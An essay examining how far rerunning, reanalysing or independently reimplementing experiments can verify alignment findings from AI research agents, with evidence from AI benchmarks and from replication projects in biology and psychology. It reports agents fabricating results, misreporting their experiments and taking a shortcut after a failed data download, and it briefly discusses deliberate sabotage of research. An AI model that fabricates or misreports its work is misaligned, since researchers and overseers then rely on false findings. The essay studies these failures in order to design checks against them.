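# Reproducible experiments as a check on AI-produced alignment findings

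## From an AI-run experiment to an alignment claim

AI alignment researchers study how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. Much of this research is experimental. Researchers train a language model in some way, put it in situations where it might lie, flatter the user or help with a crime, and count how often it does.

AI systems called research agents now run such experiments. They propose hypotheses, write and run the experiments, and report findings with little human direction. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine agents worked on training a strong model with a weak one as its teacher. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), other agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception.

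Anyone who wants to build on the findings needs a way to check them. One proposal is to rerun the experiments. If the same code gives the same numbers on the same data and models, readers no longer have to trust the agent's report of the result. How much this supports the alignment claim depends on the reasoning that connects the numbers to it.

### One cycle of a research agent

The agent works like a human machine learning researcher. It reads earlier papers, chooses a hypothesis, writes code to test it, trains or prompts a model, scores the outputs and writes a report. Then it starts again, using the result.

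Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe The AI Scientist, a system that carries out the whole research process. It builds an archive of research ideas, each with a rationale and an experimental plan, and searches the literature to discard ideas too close to published work. It writes and runs the code, taking notes after each experiment. It then uses the notes and plots to fill in a conference-paper template section by section, and an automated reviewer, also built on a language model, grades the paper. The team picked three of the papers and submitted them to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference, where the reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. One paper scored above the average acceptance threshold. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, and the team judged that none of the three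 papers would have met the bar for the main conference.

In alignment work the cycle can be short. Each agent in the study by Chen and colleagues reads a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods and writes up its first choice before any training. A separate model inspects the code. The agent then trains a small language model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and an evaluation program scores the result on test items that the agent never sees. The score appears on a forum that all the agents can read. The agent begins its next proposal in a fresh session, with a memory file of what it has tried. Five agents work in parallel for up to 48 hours.

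### The layers of a claim

Suppose an agent finishes a cycle and reports, "This fine-tuning method makes the model less deceptive." (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples.) The example is invented, but it resembles methods that both a human researcher and an agent proposed in the study by Chen and colleagues.

The claim is in ordinary language and doesn't specify a way to measure deception, so the agent needs a measurable prediction to test it. Chen and colleagues define deception as a model, under pressure, stating something it knows to be false. They treat lying on instruction as a separate case with a different mechanism. Under their definition, the prediction is that fine-tuning will make the model contradict its own beliefs less often when a prompt gives it a reason to. The experiment therefore doesn't test lying on instruction, though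 the word "deceptive" in the claim still covers it.

The experiment next needs a metric, and *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a standard set of test items for honesty in language models, offers one. Each item starts with a prompt that gives the model an incentive to assert something false. The same model then answers three plain questions, without that incentive, meant to reveal what it believes about the matter. A judge, which is a language model that scores another model's outputs, identifies the position each answer takes, and a program compares the statement with the belief. The item counts as honest, as a lie, or as neither if the model evaded, refused or had no settled belief.

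For training, the agent collects 1,000 factual questions that the model answers correctly without pressure, adds a pressuring text to each, and uses the model's unpressured answer as the target. For testing, it takes 400 MASK-style items. One script trains the model, another samples its answers, and a third calls the judge and counts the results.

Suppose the code outputs a lie rate of 42% for the original model (168 of the 400 items) and 25% for the fine-tuned model (100 items). In its report, the agent interprets this drop of 17 percentage points as a fall in deceptiveness. But suppose also that honest answers rose only from 140 to 144, while evasions and other unclear cases rose from 92 to 156. The fine-tuned model then gives far more evasive or unclear answers and is honest about as often as before. Readers would disagree about whether that makes it less deceptive, though the 25% is correct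 either way.

| Layer | In the example | In a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The method makes the model less deceptive | Untouched |
| Prediction | The model will contradict its beliefs less often under pressure | Untouched |
| Metric | Share of test items that count as lies | Applied again as it stands |
| Data and prompts | 1,000 training examples, 400 test items | Reused as they stand |
| Code | Scripts for training, sampling and scoring | Executed again |
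| Number | 42% before, 25% after | Recomputed and compared |
| Interpretation | Deceptiveness has fallen | Untouched |

A rerun tests only the reported number. Because it uses the same metric, data and code, it will expose a missing file or a broken script, but it cannot show that lies were the wrong thing to count.

There is some evidence that agents handle the code better than the interpretation. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each, and asked the papers' authors to review the results. The agents completed all the engineering without human help. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6, and complained among other things that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.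 For example, the agents had presented negative results from small, hand-made datasets as substantive findings. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and two papers are a small sample. However, nearly all the same failures recurred when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with a different model and different agent software. Papers with such flaws could easily pass a rerun of their experiments.

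### Rerun, robustness analysis and replication

Repeating an experiment can mean several things, and three terms keep them apart.

A **rerun** means running the original code again on the original data and models to check whether it gives the reported numbers. In the deception example, someone runs the agent's scripts with its training examples, its test items and the starting model, and checks whether the results are again 42% and 25%.

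**Robustness analysis** tests whether the conclusion holds under different defensible choices, with the data and the question kept fixed. An analyst might count evasions as failures, or leave out the items where the model's three plain answers disagree.

**Replication** tests the same claim with new data, new models or an independently written implementation. A second team might write new pressure prompts, fine-tune another developer's model, or program the method from its written description alone.

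The literature uses these terms much less consistently. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) found that what one discipline means by "reproducibility" another means by "replicability", so its committee set its own definitions. Reproducibility is obtaining consistent results from the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability is "obtaining consistent results across studies aimed at answering the same scientific question", where each study has obtained its own data. The committee adds generalizability for results that also hold in other contexts or populations. A rerun tests reproducibility in the committee's sense. Replication as defined above is slightly wider than the committee's replicability, since it also includes a team writing its own code for the old data. In machine learning, that is a different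 test from rerunning the old code, because the new code may not contain the same mistakes.

Other organizations have swapped the meanings of these words. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computer science, introduced article badges that used "replicability" for work with the original authors' materials and "reproducibility" for work with entirely new ones. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) acknowledges that some of the nonprofit's own "Reproducibility projects" collected new data, which most researchers would call replication. Readers who see "reproducible" in a paper therefore have to check what the researchers did.

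The distinctions matter because findings that pass one check may fail another. The best evidence comes from outside AI. In a programme called SCORE, 865 researchers examined claims from social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), when researchers repeated the same analysis on the same data, they got at least approximately the reported result for 74% of 143 papers, and precisely that result for 54%. For the robustness checks, independent analysts each chose their own way to analyse the data behind 100 papers. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of reanalyses, but came within a narrow margin of the original effect size in only 34%. With new data, 49% of 164 papers replicated, and the effects were less than half as large as in the original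 studies.

The samples differ, so these percentages do not strictly rank the three checks by difficulty. A separate, more relevant analysis within SCORE found that measures of repeatability and credibility were only weakly related. Social science is very different from fine-tuning language models, but there is no obvious reason to expect a successful rerun to predict replication much better in alignment research.

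### Why a rerun appeals as a check

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. For example, a physicist can evaluate a string theory textbook by reading it and working through its claims. Someone who knows no physics can judge the process by the reputation of the professors who wrote the book and whether other experts reviewed it. Most judgements mix the two. Researchers who read a colleague's experiment check some of it and trust the rest, because they have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. Carlsmith points out that this kind of assurance may be harder to get with AI systems.

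A rerun seems to make it unnecessary to know whether the agent was careful or what it was trying to do, because whether the scripts give 25% does not depend on the character of whoever wrote them.

These experiments are also practical to reproduce. They take place entirely on computers, so a research agent can routinely keep a complete record by saving every script and file it used. Anthropic published the code and datasets from its study. By contrast, SCORE found data for only 24% of the 600 social science papers it assessed for availability. Where both data and code were available, the share that reproduced at least approximately rose to 91%. Repeating an experiment is also easy when training takes half an hour on one processor.

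The case for reproducible experiments gets stronger as AI systems produce more findings. Anthropic suggests that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from coming up with ideas to evaluating them. Chen and colleagues' agents already produced far more methods than people could check by rerunning them, so each method had to come with a readable write-up. But a machine could rerun the methods without needing an expert reader.

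Carlsmith also gives a broader reason for optimism about experimental checks. Much alignment research resembles what he calls "normal science", in which repeated contact with data constrains ideas, as in biology or physics, and people have a fairly good record of evaluating such work. But recomputing results is only a small part of that evaluation, which also involves asking whether an experiment was well conducted, how to interpret the results, and what else they predict.

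Another of Carlsmith's examples shows how judging an output can still depend on trust in the process that produced it. A detective believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent one that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a matching rerun is good evidence that the scripts produce the number, but to get from that number to "less deceptive", the reader has to assume that the agent chose its definition, test items and scoring rule sensibly. Unless somebody examines those choices, the reader is relying on a judgement about the agent.

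### Honest error and sabotage

An agent can choose badly by mistake or on purpose. Carlsmith compares this to checking an employee's code, where a review that would catch innocent bugs may still miss bugs the employee is trying to hide. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) also distinguish research sabotage from undetected systematic errors, and argue that the errors alone could lead people to deploy a dangerous system.

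In the deception example, an honest agent might write a scoring script that labels garbled replies as "evasion", which makes a model damaged by training appear to lie less. A saboteur might choose test items it knows the model will handle well. The rerun gives 25% in both cases. Some behavior is harder to classify, such as when an agent exploits a loophole only to raise its score. Carlsmith counts this among the problems that arise even with systems that are not plotting against anyone.

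What follows is mainly about honest error, because it is common and other sciences have already developed checks for this kind of error. Yamada and colleagues list incorrect implementations of the main idea, mistakes in running experiments and inaccurate citations among the usual failures of The AI Scientist. Sabotage calls for a higher standard of evidence, because a saboteur can plan around any check it knows about. It also calls for other tools, such as monitoring what the agent does and testing what it is trying to achieve.

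## What a rerun can detect and what it cannot

Someone who wants to rerun the deception experiment, in which fine-tuning cut the lie rate from 42% to 25%, must first keep everything that could change the result the same. This includes the exact versions of the agent's scripts and of every software library they use, the training examples, the test items, the fine-tuned model and the judge model. The random seed, a number that starts the program's random-number generator, must also stay the same because it determines the order of the training examples and any random draws during training and answering. So must the hardware, including the type and number of graphics processors (GPUs), and the number of prompts they process at once. The person then runs the scripts on a clean machine, with no files left over from earlier runs, and compares the output with the report.

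### Why the numbers move

Even after all this, a rerun may not reproduce the 25% exactly. Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Researchers who want repeatable answers set the "temperature" to zero, so the software always picks the most probable token.

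That is not enough, because computers round when they add. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a simple example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because it has rounded the 0.1 away. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1, it returns 0.1. Eight numbers that should sum to zero gave 102 different totals, depending on the order of addition. In a language model, the differences are usually tiny and the most probable token stays the same. But when two tokens are nearly tied, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains, a rounding difference can swap their ranking, and all the text after that point may diverge.

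Thinking Machines found that a model's answers to the same prompt can vary on a shared server because the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. Many people instead blame the GPU's parallel cores, which finish in an unpredictable order, but when a model answers prompts, the same computation on the same batch of requests gives identical results each time. In the company's test, 1,000 answers to one prompt at temperature zero contained 80 different texts. After the routines were rewritten so that batch size did not affect the order of addition, all 1,000 were identical. Training can still vary, because one common training routine does add numbers in whatever order the cores finish.

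Changing the machine has similar effects. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, with the model always outputting the most probable token. Accuracy still varied across the combinations, but 32-bit arithmetic nearly eliminated the variation. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the effect of batching can be large enough to invalidate a benchmark procedure that ignores it. The judge's verdicts can change for the same reasons.

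Experiments that use hosted models are the hardest to rerun. If the judge runs on a company's servers, the person rerunning the experiment can't control the hardware or the batch size. If the company updates or withdraws the model, nobody can run the original experiment again. But if the agent saved every answer and verdict, a reader can at least recount them.

### How close a match to demand

A recount from saved files should match the reported number exactly, apart from rounding. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) makes this a rule for papers written by AI agents. For each number, the agent supplies a few lines of code that compute it from the raw data, and the result must round to the printed figure. If the paper gives an accuracy of 84.8% and the code returns 81.8421, the number fails the check.

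When a rerun samples new answers, the result will vary by chance. If the answers to the 400 items are independent random draws, a lie rate around 25% has a standard deviation of at most about 2.2 percentage points, and the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of at most about 3.1 points. So chance could easily explain a rerun that gives 28%, while 35% suggests that something else has changed. Retraining the model adds more variation, and the only way to learn how much is to train it several times.

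The tolerance also has to be small compared with the claimed effect. A 17-point drop would still be clear if results drifted by three points between runs, but that drift could account for all of a two-point improvement. An agent that reports an improvement that small from a single run has given little evidence for it.

### What a rerun catches

Missing material is the easiest problem to find, because the rerun stops without it. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues gave nine agents 15 open research problems in physics, chemistry and related fields, and required them to submit their code and logs along with a paper. In 128 of the 135 submissions, required files or records, such as the training logs for each seed, were missing or inadequate.

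A rerun also exposes an invented number if no code produces it, but it can miss one that the code itself generates. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that could not get its experiment to run and generated simulated results instead. Code that does this can return the same figures on every rerun. An automated judge caught the problem by reading the code, and a human reviewer noticed that the scores were unrealistic.

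Other reports describe a different experiment from the one that ran. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the submissions to Into the Unknown and found a paper that claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, and another that claimed ten seeds where the agent had run nine. A rerun may still reproduce the headline number in such cases, so the person rerunning the code has to check the paper's description against the logs.

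The same team checked 256 numbers by hand. Of the 211 that were results rather than settings, 53 lacked proper support. Only 6 of the 53 were absent from the agents' files. The other 47 were real values taken from the wrong place, such as a standard deviation reported as an error rate or the baseline's score credited to the new method. A check that only searched for the reported value somewhere in the output accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. A rerun helps catch such errors only if it links each number in the paper to the computation that should have produced it.

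Finally, a rerun can reveal that a result depends on one lucky seed, but only if someone changes the seed, because the original seed would reproduce the same result.

### How often AI-written papers misreport

In *MLR-Bench*, 8 of 10 experiments reported results from synthetic or placeholder data. All ten used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and the problem persisted even when the instructions forbade fabrication.

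The rate of integrity problems in 2026 depends heavily on the system that produced the papers. *FARS* (2026) describes an automated system that produced 166 machine learning papers, 13 of them on AI safety and alignment. Volunteer reviewers with access to the code, logs and raw outputs assessed 140 papers and flagged integrity problems in 39 (28%). Of their 282 reviews, 21 described fabricated results and 64 described design flaws, such as confounded comparisons or the suppression of unfavourable runs. A rerun would not detect most of these design flaws.

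Lee and colleagues report a much higher failure rate: 114 of 135 papers failed their integrity check. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the records, and 68 reported work that the agent had not completed. Only 2 presented hard-coded results as computed ones. The standard was strict, since a paper failed if it broke any one condition. Results also varied widely by agent. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6, Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, and the other six agents on none.

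GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it graded its own papers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions, Claude passed 12, while the official judge had passed 6. Claude still ranked OpenAI's agents as the cleanest, so the gap between agents is better established than the overall pass rate.

Nguyen and Bagci measured the error rate per number rather than per paper. Their agents wrote up and revised papers from the raw results of existing research projects, which is easier than running a whole study. In a random sample of the numbers the agents added or changed, only about 4% were wrong. A low error rate per number can still mean a high error rate per paper. If a paper contains 30 such numbers and each has an independent 4% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 71%.

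There is good evidence that recomputation fixes this kind of error. Nguyen and Bagci planted up to six errors in each of 24 papers and had an agent revise them. With no check, about three errors per paper survived. Giving the agent an optional checking tool made almost no difference, but when the check ran automatically after every edit, no planted error survived. This held even when the agent had instructions to keep its headline results favourable. A reviewing model was a poor substitute because it usually quoted a wrong number in its review but took less than 3.5 points out of 100 off the paper's score.

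Having other agents check the work can also be effective. In the two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results five times. The lead agent had been instructed to check their work, and it caught all five before the final draft.

### How well agents rerun published code

Agents can rerun papers that other agents write, and they have become very good at it. *CORE-Bench* (2024) tests whether an agent can get a published paper's code to run and read off the right result. The first version had 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine, and its makers' own agent scored 60% on the easiest level. On the hardest level, the agent gets the code, the data and a short description file, but no instructions for setting up the software. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.6% on that level and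 GPT-5 scored 26.7%. Later in 2025, the benchmark's makers declared it solved by Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code (*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*).

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues then corrected the test in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as copying the answer from a file already in the folder without running anything. On the corrected 39-task version, the top agent scored 100% and several others scored 97.4%. Two configurations also scored 100% on 19 new tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics.

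The team also ran a randomized trial in which five people reproduced results from 20 papers. Working by hand took them about twice as long as working with an agent, and 5 of the 25 manual sessions hit the three-hour limit, compared with none of the assisted ones. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent needed no help beyond the initial setup.

These scores mostly show that agents can run code that works. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that CORE-Bench draws on projects already known to be reproducible, whereas in some fields more than half of computational results fail to reproduce even with the original data and code. An agent used as a check has to report those failures. In one run that Nadgir and colleagues describe, the data folder was empty because of broken links. Instead of repairing the links, the agent searched the web for the paper's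 published results and submitted one from the wrong experimental condition. It would be sensible to require an agent to submit the execution log along with its result.

### The ceiling on repeated success

Suppose, then, that the rerun is honest and the numbers match. How much should this raise confidence in the claim?

Suppose the experiment behind a false claim has probability c of containing a shared flaw, an error in the design that makes the claim pass every check using that design. Without such a flaw, suppose the claim passes each independent check by luck with probability a, and so passes all n checks with probability aⁿ. Overall, a false claim passes all n checks with probability c + (1 − c)aⁿ. As n grows, aⁿ shrinks towards zero, so this probability falls towards c.

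The strength of the evidence is the probability of this record of success if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If true claims always pass, this ratio is 1 divided by the expression above, and it can never exceed 1/c. The table uses c = 0.1 and a = 0.05 and counts the original experiment as the first check.

| Checks passed | Chance that a false claim passes them all | Evidence for the claim | Evidence if c were zero |
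|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 6.9 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 2 | 10.2% | 9.8 to 1 | 400 to 1 |
| 10 | 10.0% | just under 10 to 1 | about 10 trillion to 1 |

The second check helps, but the next eight add almost nothing. A reader who started at 50% confidence could end up at most 91% confident, or 71% if they started at 20%. In practice, the actual limits are lower because true claims sometimes fail a check.

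The value of c here is only an illustration, but examples of shared flaws are easy to find. In Lee and colleagues' study, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings but left out all four at one setting. It then wrote a program to check that every run was complete, but the program used the same faulty list of runs, so it reported 41 out of 41 and would do so on every rerun. In the deception experiment, the shared flaw might be a scoring rule that rewards evasive answers.

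Raising the ceiling requires a smaller c, not more repetitions. Lowering c requires checks that do not reuse the original design, such as new test items, a different metric or a program written from scratch from the paper's description. Using several AI replicators helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes.

An exact rerun provides weaker evidence than any row of the table after the first. The table assumes that each new check could expose a false claim that passed earlier ones by luck. With the same code, data and seed, a false claim that passed once by luck will pass every time, so after ten perfect reruns the evidence is still 6.9 to 1.

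A rerun does protect against false reports. Suppose an agent fabricated half of its reports, and the fabricated ones always claimed success. Before a rerun, a report of success would be worth only about 1.7 to 1. If the rerun exposes every fabrication, a matching result raises this to 6.9 to 1. If the agent fabricated only one report in twenty, the increase would be from 5.3 to 6.9. Reruns are therefore most useful for unreliable agents and add less as agents get better at reporting what they did.

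### Repeatable numbers, unreliable conclusions

Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent argued in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible* (2019) that a conclusion can fail to reproduce even when every number behind it does. Machine learning researchers had put a lot of effort into making methods and numerical results reproducible, through shared code and controlled randomness. Bouthillier et al. welcomed this work, but worried that it was drawing attention away from whether the conclusions reproduce.

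Fixing the seed removes variation that a real finding should survive. Suppose two training methods are equally good, and a researcher trains one model with each. One model performs better by chance. Anyone who runs the code with the same seeds will get the same result, but the conclusion that its method is better will still be false. Bouthillier and colleagues gave examples from deep learning in which the original results could be reproduced but a slightly different experiment would not have supported the finding. They recommended properly accounting for the important sources of variation when testing a claim.

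An AI-run experiment should keep its original seed so that others can check the report, and then be rerun with other seeds to test the claim. If ten fine-tuned models in the deception experiment had lie rates from 22% to 45%, the reported 25% would still be accurate and repeatable, but it would be a poor guide to what the method does.

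## Repeating an experiment from its written description

Copying an experiment's code also copies every decision in it, including those left out of the report. To find out whether the method in the report produces the result, someone has to write the experiment again from the description, without using the original code.

In the fine-tuning experiment, the measured lie rate fell from 42% to 25%. Suppose the agent's report describes the training examples, the test items and the judge, but omits that the script cuts off every reply after 60 tokens. Suppose also that fine-tuning has made the model open its replies with a long preamble. Many replies then stop before the model has taken a position, and the judge counts them as evasions rather than lies. Rerunning the script gives about 25% every time. A second programmer, working from the report, allows 500 tokens and gets 40%, and comparing the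 two scripts reveals the cut-off.

If the second programmer had also got about 25%, the result would be very unlikely to depend on the cut-off or any other single setting that differed between the two programs. Rewriting the program from its description can therefore add evidence even when rerunning the original no longer does. But both programs share any flaw in the description, such as a scoring rule that rewards evasion. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) give the same warning about laboratory replications in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*.

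A mismatch is harder to interpret because it may have several causes. The original number may come from an accident in the code, the description may omit a step the method needs, or the second programmer may have made a mistake. Biologists and psychologists have much more experience with this problem than AI researchers do.

### Missing methods in cancer biology

Between 2013 and 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers published between 2010 and 2012. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team could not design a protocol for any of the 193 without asking the original authors for more detail. Seventeen experiments needed only a few clarifications, such as catalogue numbers or cell density, while ten needed extreme clarification. For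 one of those ten, the team had to ask how many cells to inject into each mouse, on which days to take the measurements and how the authors had calculated their ratios.

The authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, and gave no useful help or never answered for 32%. One reply to a request for details was simply that "a standard procedure was used". The data needed to calculate the original effect size were public for only 4 experiments, and the team could not get them for 68% even by asking.

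A full protocol did not guarantee that the experiment would work. Reviewers approved plans for 87 experiments before any laboratory work began. The team started 76 of them and had to change the procedure in 51, for example because tumours failed to grow in the mice. It made all the necessary changes in only 21 of those. In the end it completed 50 experiments from 23 papers.

When a team cannot finish repeating an experiment, the original claim remains untested. In one case, the team needed at least 80% of its cancer cells to carry a working copy of a particular gene. It tried new cells, new genetic material and the original authors' suggestions, but never reached 80% and gave up as the costs rose. The cause may have been a missing instruction, an error by the team or a problem in the original work, and the team had no way to tell which.

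The completed experiments mostly found much weaker effects than the originals. Errington and colleagues compared 97 positive effects for which the original papers gave numbers. They measured each effect as the difference between two groups divided by the spread within them. The median was 2.96 in the original experiments and 0.43 in the replications, which is 85% smaller. The replications found a statistically significant effect in the same direction for 42 of the 97, or 43%. The team would have expected about 87% if the originals had been accurate. By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if chance would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time when no effect exists.

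Success rates differed under other criteria. Of 112 effects, 46% passed at least three of five tests of success. The rate was 40% for the positive effects and 80% for the 15 cases where the original authors had reported no effect.

There is little evidence that the poor descriptions also caused the weaker effects. The quality of the authors' clarifications had no consistent association with whether an effect replicated, but the sample was small, and some of the worst-described experiments may never have got far enough to be included.

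### The dispute over failed replications

After a replication fails, small differences from the original can start to look important. In one of the cancer studies, reviewers raised no concerns beforehand about using different cell lines from the same disease. When the results showed no significant effect, reviewers said the cell lines were the likely reason. They may have been right, but confirming it would require another experiment.

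In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 psychology studies from three leading journals. The replicators used the original materials when they could get them and sent their protocols to the original researchers for comment, so they had far more to work with than the published text. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. The average effect size, measured as a correlation where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, fell from 0.403 to 0.197.

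Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*, replied that many of the replications had not repeated the original studies faithfully. In one case, the original researchers had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while the replicators asked Americans to imagine those of a honeymoon. In another, young children had done a difficult search task on a large screen in the original study, while older children did an easier task on a small screen in the replication.

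Gilbert and colleagues based their main statistical evidence on the original authors' opinions of the replication protocols. Before each replication, the collaboration had asked the original authors whether they endorsed the protocol, and 69% did. Studies with endorsed protocols replicated 59.7% of the time, and the others 15.4%. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that unfaithful protocols had biased the results towards failure, and that the data gave no evidence of a replication crisis.

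Anderson, Bahník and colleagues (2016) disputed both the examples and the inference of Gilbert and colleagues in *Response to Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*. Original authors had recommended or endorsed three of the six differences that Gilbert and colleagues listed, and a fourth study replicated successfully despite the change. Of the 29 authors who had not endorsed a protocol, 18 had not responded. Authors who doubted their own findings may also have been less willing to endorse a replication, which would produce the same gap even if the protocols were sound. When the collaboration rated how closely each replication resembled its original, the ratings had almost no correlation with success.

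Both sides had a reasonable case, because the data could not show whether a replication failed because of a bad protocol or a weak finding. Anderson and colleagues themselves wrote that neither an optimistic nor a pessimistic conclusion was yet warranted. As a better test, they proposed revising the disputed protocols until they were endorsed and then running the studies again.

Many Labs 5, a project led by Charles Ebersole and published in 2020, tested whether unfaithful protocols explained failed replications. It took ten of the studies whose authors had objected to the replication protocol, revised the protocols with expert review, and had several laboratories test the old and new versions. Expert review hardly raised the median correlation, which was 0.04 with the old protocols and 0.05 with the revised ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. Ten studies cannot settle the question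 for all of psychology, but unfaithful protocols should have been most likely to explain the failures in these cases.

### Newer and larger projects

The measured success rate of replications depends heavily on how success is defined. In the social science programme SCORE, replications succeeded for about half of the papers. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), the programme's replication paper, applies 13 criteria, which give success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest figure comes from pooling the original evidence with the new, which favours the original claim. The typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, so small samples were not a major problem.

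The same paper explains why no replication is exact. Suppose a study from 2009 showed Americans a picture of President Obama. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president or, in another country, that country's leader. The right choice depends on why the picture mattered, which a description of the procedure may not make clear. In alignment research, a team testing an old honesty method on a new model would similarly have to decide whether to keep the original pressure prompts, which may not pressure the new model.

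The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative came closer to testing the written description alone. For *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (2026), a coordinating team copied each experiment's method into a protocol, left a visible gap wherever a detail was missing, and assigned the experiment to three laboratories. The laboratories filled the gaps without seeing the original paper or its result, and the team did not use information from the original authors to complete the protocols. The laboratories finished 143 replications of 56 experiments. A committee that did not know the results accepted 90 of these replications as valid, covering 45 experiments. Between 20% and 44% of the experiments replicated, depending on the criterion.

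| Project | What it repeated | Significant again | Typical effect, original and repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration | 100 psychology studies | 36% | Mean correlation 0.40, then 0.20 |
| Cancer biology project | 97 positive effects | 43% | Median standardized difference 2.96, then 0.43 |
| SCORE | Claims from 164 social science papers | 49% | Median correlation 0.25, then 0.10 |
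| Brazilian initiative | 45 biomedical experiments | 20% | Median difference between groups 80%, then 8% |

Some of the shrinkage in the table would occur even if every replication were perfect. The projects mostly chose positive findings, and a study is more likely to report a positive finding when chance has exaggerated the effect.

Having several laboratories repeat the same experiment let the Brazilian team see how much the missing details mattered. If those details explained all the disagreement, the three laboratories' results should have differed from one another about as much as they differed from the original. They were somewhat closer to one another than to the original, and the team concluded that part of the problem lay in the published experiments themselves, for example in selective reporting. But the laboratories' results also differed a good deal from one another, and the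 laboratories departed from their registered protocols in 95% of replications, most often because the cells or animals did not behave as expected.

The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative also distinguishes two kinds of replication attempt. In a "one-shot" attempt, the laboratory fixes the protocol beforehand and accepts the result. This probably underestimates how many findings are real, because methods often need adjustment. In a "best-shot" attempt, the laboratory keeps adjusting the protocol until the experiment works. This can overestimate how many findings are real, because the laboratory is aiming for the original result. An AI agent that has read the paper has access to the result it is supposed to reach, and it can adjust a program hundreds of times in a day.

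### Hidden details in machine learning

Machine learning papers often leave out details that matter, even though the code records everything the researchers did. A well-known example is PPO, an algorithm that trains models through rewards and that largely replaced an earlier one, TRPO. The papers credited PPO's better performance to a new rule for limiting how far each training step could move the model. In 2020 Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues examined the code and found that most of PPO's advantage came from a set of smaller additions, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. Rerunning the official code would have given no reason to doubt the papers' explanation, but implementing only the central idea would have produced a much smaller improvement.

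Software also gives researchers a way to settle the psychologists' dispute. If a rewritten experiment gives 40% and the original gives 25%, a researcher can move parts of one program into the other until the number changes. In the deception example, copying over the 60-token cut-off would bring the lie rate back down, which would show both that the rewrite was competent and that the report had omitted something essential. A cancer biologist cannot do this with the original mice, but an AI-run experiment that trains for half an hour is short enough to repeat for dozens of such swaps.

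The original code should therefore stay sealed during the rewrite and be available afterwards, because disagreements are much harder to resolve without it. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites Edward Raff's attempt to reproduce 255 machine learning papers without using the authors' code. He succeeded with 162, or about 64%, which is higher than most of the figures from psychology and biology. The 93 failures could have come from the papers or from the person reproducing them.

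### How well agents rebuild papers

Reimplementing experiments by hand takes too long to do routinely. If agents could reimplement them reliably, every finding from an AI-run study could come with an independent implementation.

*PaperBench* (2025) was an early test of whether AI agents can repeat an experiment from its written description. An agent receives a machine learning paper and must write all the code to reproduce its results, without looking at the authors' code. A separate program then runs what the agent wrote. The 20 papers came from a leading conference, and their authors helped to write the detailed marking schemes. In April 2025 the best agent earned 21% of the marks on average. The agents received a list of clarifications for each paper, so even that score does not measure what an agent can do from the published text alone.

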